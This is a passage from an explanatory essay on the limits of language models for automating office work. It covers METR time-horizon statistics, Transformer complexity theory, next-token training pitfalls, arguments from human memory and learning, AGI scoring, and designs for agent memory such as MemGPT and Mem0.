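Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR found an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's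 original estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, where a constant hazard predicts 93 minutes. METR (2026) puts its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and says they are wider for Opus 4.5, so this one model is weak evidence, but the predictions are too high for the other models as well.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded him to add a second parameter, c:

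P = 0.5^((t/h)^c)

This is the old formula when c is 1, but when c is below 1, the risk of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Estimates of c cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people is 0.37. At 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops to 44 minutes, much closer to the measured 27. The falling risk might mean that agents recover from their mistakes, and the lower value for people might mean that people recover better.

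Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks are easy and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them, while the other half are hard and the chance is 30%. The agent then succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. The success rate drops by a quarter with the second hour but only by a sixth with the third, so the hourly risk of failure appears to fall. That risk is actually constant within every task, and it appears to fall only because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that the usual curves can never rule it out.

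METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results of repeated runs of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success in every run of every task, six runs, METR's usual number, would all have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depends much more on the particular task than on random slips. Trying again rarely helps with the tasks it always fails. An employer could safely delegate the tasks it always completes, but would first have to identify them.

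Zhao used such repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task, and found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggest that the risk rises. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Zhao also assumes that a three-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm.

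The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99% horizon is about four minutes under a constant hazard and about 15 seconds with c at 0.6. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Compounding error is a problem for long tasks, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how severe it is at the success rates employers want.

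### What a Transformer can compute

Another line of research studies what a Transformer could do if its weights were perfect. One example is finding the final order of five books on a shelf after a thousand instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth". The obvious method is to carry out the swaps one after another. A Transformer that answers at once cannot do this, because information passes only once through a fixed number of layers. It could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

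*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes this limit using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require. A Transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Tracking the five books belongs to a class called NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, and that this is one of them, but nobody has proved it.

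The theorem concerns lists that grow without limit. It does not prevent a hundred-layer model from handling every list an office will produce, since the pairing method needs only twenty rounds for a million swaps. In practice, models fail much earlier. Adding a list of numbers lies within TC0, yet the leading models in the test by Sinha and colleagues could not chain more than six additions without written reasoning. That weakness must come from what the models learned in training, because the theorem allows far better performance.

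The one-pass limit disappears when the model can write down its working. After each swap, it writes out the new order, so the next pass only has to read the last line and apply one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a Transformer can do every task of this kind if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. In the proof, the Transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. A Transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

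Reconciling accounts and checking a timetable for clashes both lie in P, so a critic cannot rule them out on computing power alone. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and it uses an idealised form of attention. The method may also need too much computation to be practical. If the number of steps grows as the square of the input, a file of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million passes through the network, and the working has to fit in the context window. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, that written steps let a Transformer with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many. A larger model of the same depth still has the one-pass limit, while inference compute removes it, so these theorems support wide scaling, which includes inference compute, over narrow scaling.

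### Training on answers already partly given

LeCun's formula assumes that the model predicts each token well as long as every earlier token is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) question that assumption in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They accept that next-token prediction can in principle represent any distribution over text, because the probability of a text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. They are concerned with what a model learns when it is trained to predict one token at a time.

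Their test resembles finding a route on an underground map where several separate lines run out from one central station. The model receives the links between neighbouring stations in random order, the start, which is always the central station, and the destination. It must then write out the stops along the way. The only real decision is which line to take, and an easy way to get it right is to trace the links back from the destination and reverse the result.

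During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier stops when it predicts the next one. To predict the fourth stop, it only has to look up the link from the third. This shortcut requires no planning and works for every stop except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model predicts the later stops with the shortcut, it no longer learns the backward method from them, and the first stop becomes very hard to learn. When the trained model is used, it isn't given the first stop, so it guesses a line. It then follows that line correctly, but a wrong guess takes it to the wrong station.

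The models failed even on new maps of the same kind as those in training. Mamba, an architecture without attention, failed in the same way. The cause is therefore the training method, and replacing the Transformer would not remove it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no software added afterwards can extract a plan that the model never learned. This seems too strong for their own task, since with five lines, a program that rejected wrong destinations would need about five attempts on average. But their point holds for longer plans, because ten such decisions in a row allow nearly ten million routes, far too many to try if feedback comes only at the end.

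A different training objective can help. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier stops, so the model had to predict the whole route from the map alone. This removed the shortcut, and the model learned the task in some settings. RL doesn't reveal the correct earlier stops either, since the model works from its own output and is rewarded only if it reaches the destination. That alone does not teach it to look ahead, but a model that can write down its working will sometimes trace the route backwards first, and RL can reinforce the habit. This is an inference from how RL works, and it depends on the model occasionally finding the method by itself.

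The experiment shows that next-token training can miss an easy solution, but not how often this happens with ordinary text, which includes many worked examples and explanations of how people reached their decisions. The risk is probably greatest in work where an early choice depends on a later one, such as drafting a contract's definitions to fit clauses not yet written.

### Claimed proofs of impossibility

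The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024, that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine a learner that can draw any number of examples of how people behave in different situations, and must use them to produce a program that behaves as people do noticeably more often than chance. They argue that any efficient method for doing this could also solve a problem that complexity theorists believe has no efficient solution. If they are right, and that problem has no efficient solution, then no amount of data or computing power that a company could realistically buy would be enough.

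Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap between van Rooij and colleagues' claim and their proof. The claim is about human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones designed to be hard to learn. It is easy to prove that no program can shorten every possible file, yet compression works well on English because English is full of patterns. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues' proof shows at most that no method can learn everything. To apply it to people, they would need to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

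The objection seems decisive against this proof. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. He also believes that any proof of this kind faces fundamental barriers.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that the same is true of the open-ended environments in which people act. They reject two standard replies: that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores as the product of leaked test questions, badly built tests and training aimed at the tests.

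The first reply is weak because training may not find a suitable network even if one exists. But the argument applies more to copying a human being than to doing office work. An insurance clerk cannot predict the economy, the weather or the customers either, but still settles claims correctly. To rule out automation, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the job itself needs a kind of model that people have and machines cannot acquire.

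### Models with tools and error checks

Tools only add to what a model can do, so a proof that a model can compute something without tools also holds for an agent that contains the model, but a proof that it cannot often does not. For example, an agent given the thousand swaps can write a short program and have a computer run it. The claim by van Rooij and colleagues would be harder to get around if its proof were sound, because it applies to any system that gets its human-like behaviour from learning, with or without tools.

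Error checks can slow the compounding of errors. Suppose that a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, and that a check catches nine out of ten errors in time for the model to correct them. The remaining error rate is 0.1%, so the length of task that the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. For this reason, Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but treats it as a question for testing whether the errors of a trained model with a verifier are independent and impossible to recover from, as the argument assumes.

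Whether a model's errors get corrected depends on how its work is checked. A test suite for a computer program finds many errors that the model missed. A model that rereads its own legal memo may overlook the same point twice, and Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their answers did not fully stop old errors from causing new ones. Errors must also be caught in time, because an agent can revise a letter to a client as often as necessary before sending it but cannot unsend it. LeCun's formula is most accurate for work in which mistakes are hard to detect and impossible to reverse. Only studies of actual jobs can establish how much office work fits that description.

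## Comparing language models with how people learn and remember

Only people are known to be able to do every white-collar job, so some critics look for the limits of language models by comparing them with people. They argue that attention-based models reproduce only part of human cognition. In their view, the brain has separate systems for remembering events, pursuing goals and deciding what to learn, and making a Transformer larger does not add the systems it lacks. Even if they are right, this rules out full automation only if white-collar work needs the missing abilities and machines cannot get the same results another way.

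### Fast and slow memory

The most developed comparison concerns memory. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why the brain stores memories in two ways. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records individual events after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and learns what many events have in common.

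According to the theory, the brain needs both because new learning can damage old knowledge. McClelland and his colleagues showed this with a small neural network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that robins fly and salmon swim. When they then trained it only on penguins, which are birds but swim, its knowledge of other animals got worse, because the same connections stored everything. When they mixed penguins in with the old examples, the network learned more slowly but kept what it knew. An animal cannot make the world repeat old examples, so in the theory the hippocampus stores a new event separately and replays it to the neocortex many times, in between older memories. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites evidence that the brain replays recent experiences at high speed during sleep, which researchers link to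 forming long-term memories.

A Transformer's weights resemble the neocortex in that training changes them in small steps over an enormous mixture of examples, and they end up holding mostly general knowledge. The context window serves some of the functions of the hippocampus, although many people conclude that language models have no counterpart to it. The window stores a new fact immediately and separately from the weights, and attention retrieves the fact when it is needed. In 2021 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a Transformer with modified position encoding develops units resembling the cells that represent location in the hippocampal region.

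So the model has a rough counterpart to each system, but nothing like the replay that carries information from one to the other. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953. He did not remember practising a drawing task from one day to the next, but his performance improved anyway. A model with fixed weights does not improve even in that way. But it can read hundreds of pages of notes at the start of every session, which no patient could do.

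Interference may be less of an obstacle than the theory suggests. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, writes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that his field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems, though he still thinks people are better than AI at continual learning.

### Missing parts and missing thought

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared language models with other parts of the brain. He likened the Transformer to cortical tissue, because it can learn from almost any kind of data, and a model's written reasoning to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. He thought RL might correspond to the basal ganglia, which help animals learn from reward. He saw no obvious equivalent of the hippocampus, and nothing like the amygdala or the other evolutionarily old structures behind emotion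 and instinct. He used the comparison to explain why nobody would hire a current model as an intern.

The list is a weak argument, because knowing that a model has no amygdala does not help anyone predict which invoices it will get wrong. Karpathy himself also said in the same interview that companies are building "ghosts", not animals, meaning systems that come from imitating text instead of from evolution.

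*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, distinguishes formal from functional competence in language. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, understanding other people and keeping track of a situation. In brain scans, the regions that process language respond very little to arithmetic or logic puzzles, and some people who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. If the two abilities are separate in people, a system trained to predict words might become fluent without learning to think. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time to be close to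 human level in formal competence but patchy in functional competence.

Given the later mathematics results, this patchiness is a poor argument against Transformers in general, though those results relied on RL and long reasoning, roughly as one would expect from the distinction. The functional ability that still looks doubtful is keeping track of a situation over weeks or months, which is again a question of memory.

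### Scoring models on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how they reduced the theory's 16 broad abilities to ten. They dropped six physical or sensory abilities and worked from the rest, splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval.

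Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. A grader gives the system small tasks like those psychologists give people and judges whether it can do them. For memory storage, the tasks include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
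|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score more than doubled in two years, while the storage score stayed at zero. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, the confident false statements that count against retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They describe long context windows as a "capability contortion", a strength that developers use to cover for a weakness, and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

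GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it could do 57% of anyone's job. The test gives points for rhythm and musical judgment, and GPT-5 loses several for processing images and sound slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they warn that a system could reach 90% with zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses that problem by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so that a single zero pulls the result almost to zero. GPT-5's average on the four parts of working memory is 43.8%, but its geometric mean is 1.9% because it scored zero on the auditory part. This seems too harsh for office work, since processing invoices rarely requires remembering a melody.

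The published scores stop at GPT-5, so the zero for storage dates from 2025, though standard models still have fixed weights. Nobody appears to have scored a 2026 model on all ten. The closest substitute is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence. It finds evidence on several dimensions and no direct evaluation of others.

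### Learning that depends on engineers

Dupoux and colleagues argue that language models lack control over their own learning. Children decide when to watch, when to try something and when to ask. Engineers make those decisions for a language model by choosing the data, designing the rewards and determining when pretraining ends and reinforcement learning begins. Once they release the model, it learns "essentially nothing". Dupoux and colleagues say a larger training set cannot solve this, because real life always contains cases the data did not cover and keeps changing.

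They divide learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting and seeing what happens. A controller, System M, switches between them according to signals such as surprise or uncertainty. A new claims handler might watch a colleague settle a case, try the next one, notice that a clause makes no sense, and ask about it. In a language model, pretraining is a form of System A and RL a form of System B, but staff at the company that trains the model decide when to switch between them, as System M would.

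Dupoux and colleagues propose automating System M by imitating evolution. An outer process would adjust the starting design of simulated agents, and each agent would then learn for a whole lifetime. Since each lifetime would produce only one score, the process might need millions of lifetimes. They call the proposal a blueprint, have not built it, and think that broad, fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. That estimate is for systems that learn as freely as children do. An insurance company could use systems that learn much less freely, particularly if engineers, or AI systems doing engineers' work, can keep supplying the training that a job needs.

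### Training every task

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that existing algorithms would be enough to automate white-collar work, provided that companies collected the right data for each task. They argued that the work is valuable enough to pay for collecting that data.

A rough estimate makes this plausible. If training exercises cost $1 million per task (an invented figure), covering all 18,786 tasks in O\*NET would cost about $19 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

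Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, replies that the list leaves out most of the work. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said that part of her job was to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are useful. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next laboratory has a different small task, and nobody can build a training pipeline for each. A person can learn the task from a few explanations and some practice. He thinks every job involves a hundred such tasks a day, and that they change daily.

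If Patel is right, the cost estimate has to cover many more tasks. With a thousand local variants of each task, the total cost would be $19 trillion, and companies would have to keep paying as working practices changed. This figure assumes that training on one laboratory's slides doesn't help a model with another laboratory's. A model that generalised well might need training on only a few variants of each task and then adapt to the rest from a page of instructions.

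Patel also points out that AI companies pay suppliers to build RL exercises that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they will not. But a company may train a model on Excel because customers will pay for that next quarter, whatever its researchers expect in three years. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to build in skills with common tools once instead of having every copy learn them separately. His stronger evidence is the amount of expert labour involved. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares it to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their thinking into programs.

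### How well models generalise

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major problem. He traces much of it to poor generalisation. In his interview with Patel, he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, because their ability carries over to other things.

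Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* makes a similar comparison with driving. A teenager learns in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions of hours and, in August 2025, Waymo was still working towards driving on motorways and in snow. But the 100 hours leave out the roughly 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. They also leave out the evolution of the brain, whose design Second Thoughts estimates reflects hundreds of millions of optimised decisions. If pretraining is the equivalent of evolution and childhood together, the fair comparison is between the teenager's 100 hours and what a pretrained model can learn from new material in its context window.

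Second Thoughts doubted that models learn anything really new from examples in the context window. It argued that the examples might only remind a model of ideas from its training, since a model that could learn new ideas this way should have been able to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule from a couple of examples. Later results count strongly against this argument. A later test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Only six months earlier, Dupoux and colleagues had proposed comparing AI with people by the number of trials each needs to learn a new video game.

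Astra's score also depended on its access to earlier reasoning. It scored 62.7% with the standard software of ARC Prize, which runs the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. This suggests that a model with fixed weights can learn quickly during a session if it keeps access to its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize cautions against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. The test's environments are also small and self-contained, whereas an employee might learn only after six months that a decision was wrong.

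Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would not expect success in such games to carry over to ordinary life. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the "big world hypothesis" he shares with his former student Khurram Javed. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always an approximation, which the agent has to keep updating from its own experience. Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but he does not explain how to measure this. Commercial interest doesn't help decide who is right, because he and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and most people who think fixed weights are good enough run or work for companies that sell models with fixed weights.

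### Can a long context replace experience?

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning matters for AI's current path. He thinks someone will eventually solve continual learning and that this will produce a new type of AI, but that systems built on language models will keep getting more powerful without it. Lambert thinks existing systems are already AGI, so he and Patel are partly answering different questions. AI could keep improving impressively for years and still leave some tasks in every office to people.

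Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an interview with Patel in February 2026, saying that the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and learning within a long context could together be enough. A large context window holds a million tokens, which a person would need days or weeks to read. His main example was programming, where models have improved rapidly without learning on the job. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase records nearly everything a newcomer needs to know. Amodei replied that this objection supports his point, because a model that can read what it needs does not have to learn it over months.

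Which of the two is right probably depends on the job. A claims handler can write down an agreement with a repair shop. The handler's sense of which repair shops pad their estimates is harder to put into words, though a model might reconstruct it from several years of invoices. A video editor's sense of what a particular client will like may exist only in the editor's mind.

Even in programming, a language model can read code without becoming familiar with it. Snorkel AI, which sells training data, quotes Asawa, a researcher working on a continual-learning benchmark, as saying that coding agents explore the same codebase from scratch in every new session. A person has a rough picture of the codebase after one or two tasks.

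*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* takes the most pessimistic view of long contexts. A model that learns from its context is, in effect, choosing among explanations that its training made available. More evidence helps it choose, but if the right explanation is far outside that range, a larger context window will not supply it. It is difficult to say how far outside the range ordinary office work lies. A new billing system is probably a variation on familiar ones, while an original scientific theory may not be.

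### Learning by the thousand

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answers Patel differently in a comment reproduced with *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He accepts that current methods need perhaps a thousand times more data than a person does. But he argues that a company can have tens of thousands of copies at work, notice where they fail, build new training exercises and update the model they all share. Although no single copy learns efficiently, the group could then learn a skill faster than a person.

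If a person needs 100 hours to learn a skill and the system needs a thousand times as much experience, the system needs 100,000 hours. Ten thousand copies can gather that in ten hours each, plus retraining time. This works well for skills that thousands of workers share, such as preparing a tax return, but not when the experience comes from a single source. Patel's biologist has to interpret slides prepared in a way that only one laboratory uses, and ten thousand copies cannot all spend a year with the same client. Kokotajlo recognises this limit and gives the example of winning a war, since a system cannot practise in a thousand different wars.

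Kokotajlo also expects AI systems that automate programming and research to speed up the search for better learning methods, cutting 5 to 15 years of work to 1 to 3. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create it. This objection is not decisive, since engineers have often built machines with abilities they lacked themselves. But Kokotajlo's forecast does not support the case for scaling alone, because it relies on the invention of a new method.

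### Whether a machine needs the brain's division of labour

The theory of complementary learning systems gives a reason for caution about copying the brain. The hippocampus replays memories because an animal cannot store its old experiences and go through them again in full. An AI company does store its training data, so when it trains a model on new material it can mix in as much of the old as it likes. McClelland and his colleagues protected their network's knowledge of robins and salmon in the same way. A machine that learns without forgetting needs some equivalent of replay, but that could be a scheduled training run in a data centre.

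Some of the brain's organisation may also arise in a network without anyone designing it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and broadcasts a small selection of their results to all the others, making that information available for reasoning and speech. Some AI researchers have tried to build a workspace into new architectures, but Dupoux and colleagues describe this work as still at an early stage. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like structure inside a language model.

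The finding weakens arguments that infer a model's abilities from its architecture. A Transformer has no built-in workspace or prefrontal cortex, but training may produce something that does a similar job. The term "workspace-like" does not specify how close the resemblance is, and a structural resemblance does not show that the model reasons as people do. The finding also has little bearing on long-term memory, because a workspace holds what a system is currently processing. Larger pretraining runs might well improve the workspace without adding any lasting memory.

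## How memory is added to agents

An agent that does the same job for months accumulates far more text than its model can take in at once. In a made-up example, an agent handles 40 supplier invoices every working day, and each one uses 2,000 tokens of emails, purchase orders and tool output. At 80,000 tokens a day, the agent fills a million-token context window by the middle of the third week and accumulates about 5 million tokens in three months. The model's weights do not change in use, so the agent loses whatever drops out of the window unless software has stored it elsewhere.

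A larger context window postpones the problem but requires more computation. In ordinary attention, each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so a history ten times longer takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that models recall information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from its beginning or end. Even an agent with room for everything would probably do better if it read only what it needed.

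*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with a long context window or a good search tool can still lack reliable memory, because memory requires deciding what to store, when to update it and what to delete, as well as what to read.

### The write, manage and read loop

Du describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and summarises it in two equations:

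a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

Here x is a new input, such as an invoice, M is everything in the memory, and g is the agent's current goals. R selects the part of M relevant to x, and π, the language model, chooses an action a. U then updates M to M′ using the input, the action, its result o and any feedback r, such as a manager's correction. U covers both writing to memory and managing it, and managing includes merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting entries.

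Suppose the invoice agent starts on 6 July 2026. In its first week, it records that a supplier, Marlow Packaging, allows 30 days for payment. On 12 August, Marlow emails that orders placed from 1 September will be due in 14 days. The agent now has two notes that seem to contradict each other, but the old one remains true for orders placed before September. On 8 September, two invoices arrive, and the agent has to find the right terms for each. The invoice for an order from 28 August is due in 30 days, and the one for an order from 2 September is due in 14.

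Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps, because the agent acts on what it has stored and then stores the results. If the agent pays the September order after 30 days and records "paid on Marlow's usual terms", that record becomes further evidence for the wrong terms.

### Finding notes by similarity

The most common designs search by meaning. A separate neural network turns each note into a vector, called an embedding, so that notes about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software does the same with the agent's query and computes the cosine similarity between the query vector q and each note's vector m:

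similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

It then places the highest-scoring notes, often the top ten, in the context window. This works even when the query and the note share no words, and it scales to millions of notes. But "Marlow allows 30 days" and "Marlow allows 14 days" have nearly the same topic, so similarity barely helps to choose between them. The query can also differ from the note the agent needs. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?", which does not much resemble the relevant crash log. An invoice that omits the payment terms might also fail to retrieve Marlow's email.

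*Generative Agents* (2023) combined similarity with two other measures. It simulated a small town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a growing list of observations. Every note's score was the sum of three parts:

- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the agent last retrieved the note.
- Importance is the model's own rating of the note, from 1 to 10.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity to the query.

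Before adding the parts, the software rescales each one so that its lowest value among all the notes becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose that on 8 September the invoice agent looks up the terms for the September order. It last retrieved the old terms 24 hours ago and has not retrieved the August email since that email arrived 648 hours ago. The other numbers are invented, and the rescaled values are in brackets.

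| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow allows 30 days | 0.887 (1.00) | 3 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) | 3.00 |
| Marlow allows 14 days for orders from 1 September | 0.039 (0.00) | 3 (1.00) | 0.85 (0.93) | 1.93 |
| The printer needs toner | 0.367 (0.39) | 1 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.00) | 0.39 |

If the window has room for only one note, the agent gets the outdated terms. Retrieving them also marks them as recently used, which keeps them ranked higher next time. If there is room for both notes, the model can read the dates and choose correctly, so this failure becomes more likely as the store fills up with similar notes. The importance rating does not help much, because its scale runs from brushing teeth to a break-up, and a change in payment terms would probably rank near the bottom. A developer could easily write a better scale for an accounts department, but *Beyond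 Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

The simulated characters also drew general conclusions from their notes, a step that *Generative Agents* calls reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the model wrote higher-level statements and stored them as new notes. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a character named Klaus chose the neighbour he ran into most often, but with reflection he chose a woman who shared his interest in research. The same step could lead the invoice agent to conclude from twenty payments that "Marlow always allows 30 days", and that conclusion would stay in its memory after the change unless something connected it to the email.

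### Paging and compaction

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window serves as the fast memory. It contains fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then save important information to the notes or to an outside archive. When the window is full, the software removes enough messages to free about half of it and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The full messages remain in a database that the model can search.

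This design keeps all the information, but the model has to search for it at the right times. If the invoice agent saved "Marlow: 30 days" in its editable notes and failed to change the line in August, it would see the old terms every time it ran, and nothing obvious would prompt it to search the database for an email that contradicts them.

MemGPT's running summary is an early form of compaction, in which an agent summarises its own history when the context window fills and continues from the summary. Compaction is simple and needs no search system. However, it repeatedly summarises earlier summaries, which Du says tends to remove rare details. This problem is called summarization drift. In one illustration, an agent learns on its first day never to call the production database directly, loses the instruction after about three rounds of summarising, and then calls the database.

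The invoice agent would compact its history about five times in three months. If a rarely used instruction has an 80% chance of surviving each compaction (an invented figure), it has a 33% chance of surviving all five. Du therefore recommends also keeping the raw records outside the context window.

### Stores that revise their facts

Other designs, such as the one in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), store short facts and correct them as new information arrives. After each exchange, a language model reads the latest two messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation, and extracts any facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar stored facts. The model then decides whether to add the new fact, use it to update an old one, delete an old one that it contradicts, or do nothing.

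If the model responds to Marlow's email by updating the old note to "30 days for orders before 1 September, 14 days after", the agent will get both invoices right. If it deletes the old note because the email contradicts it, the agent will have no correct terms for the order of 28 August. Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, and a better model should make this mistake less often.

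Instructions can also reduce the risk. *Uni-Mem* (2026) tells its model to overwrite a record only when new information explicitly corrects or replaces the same fact. A prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, instructs the model to delete as little as possible and to preserve conditions and exceptions that still hold.

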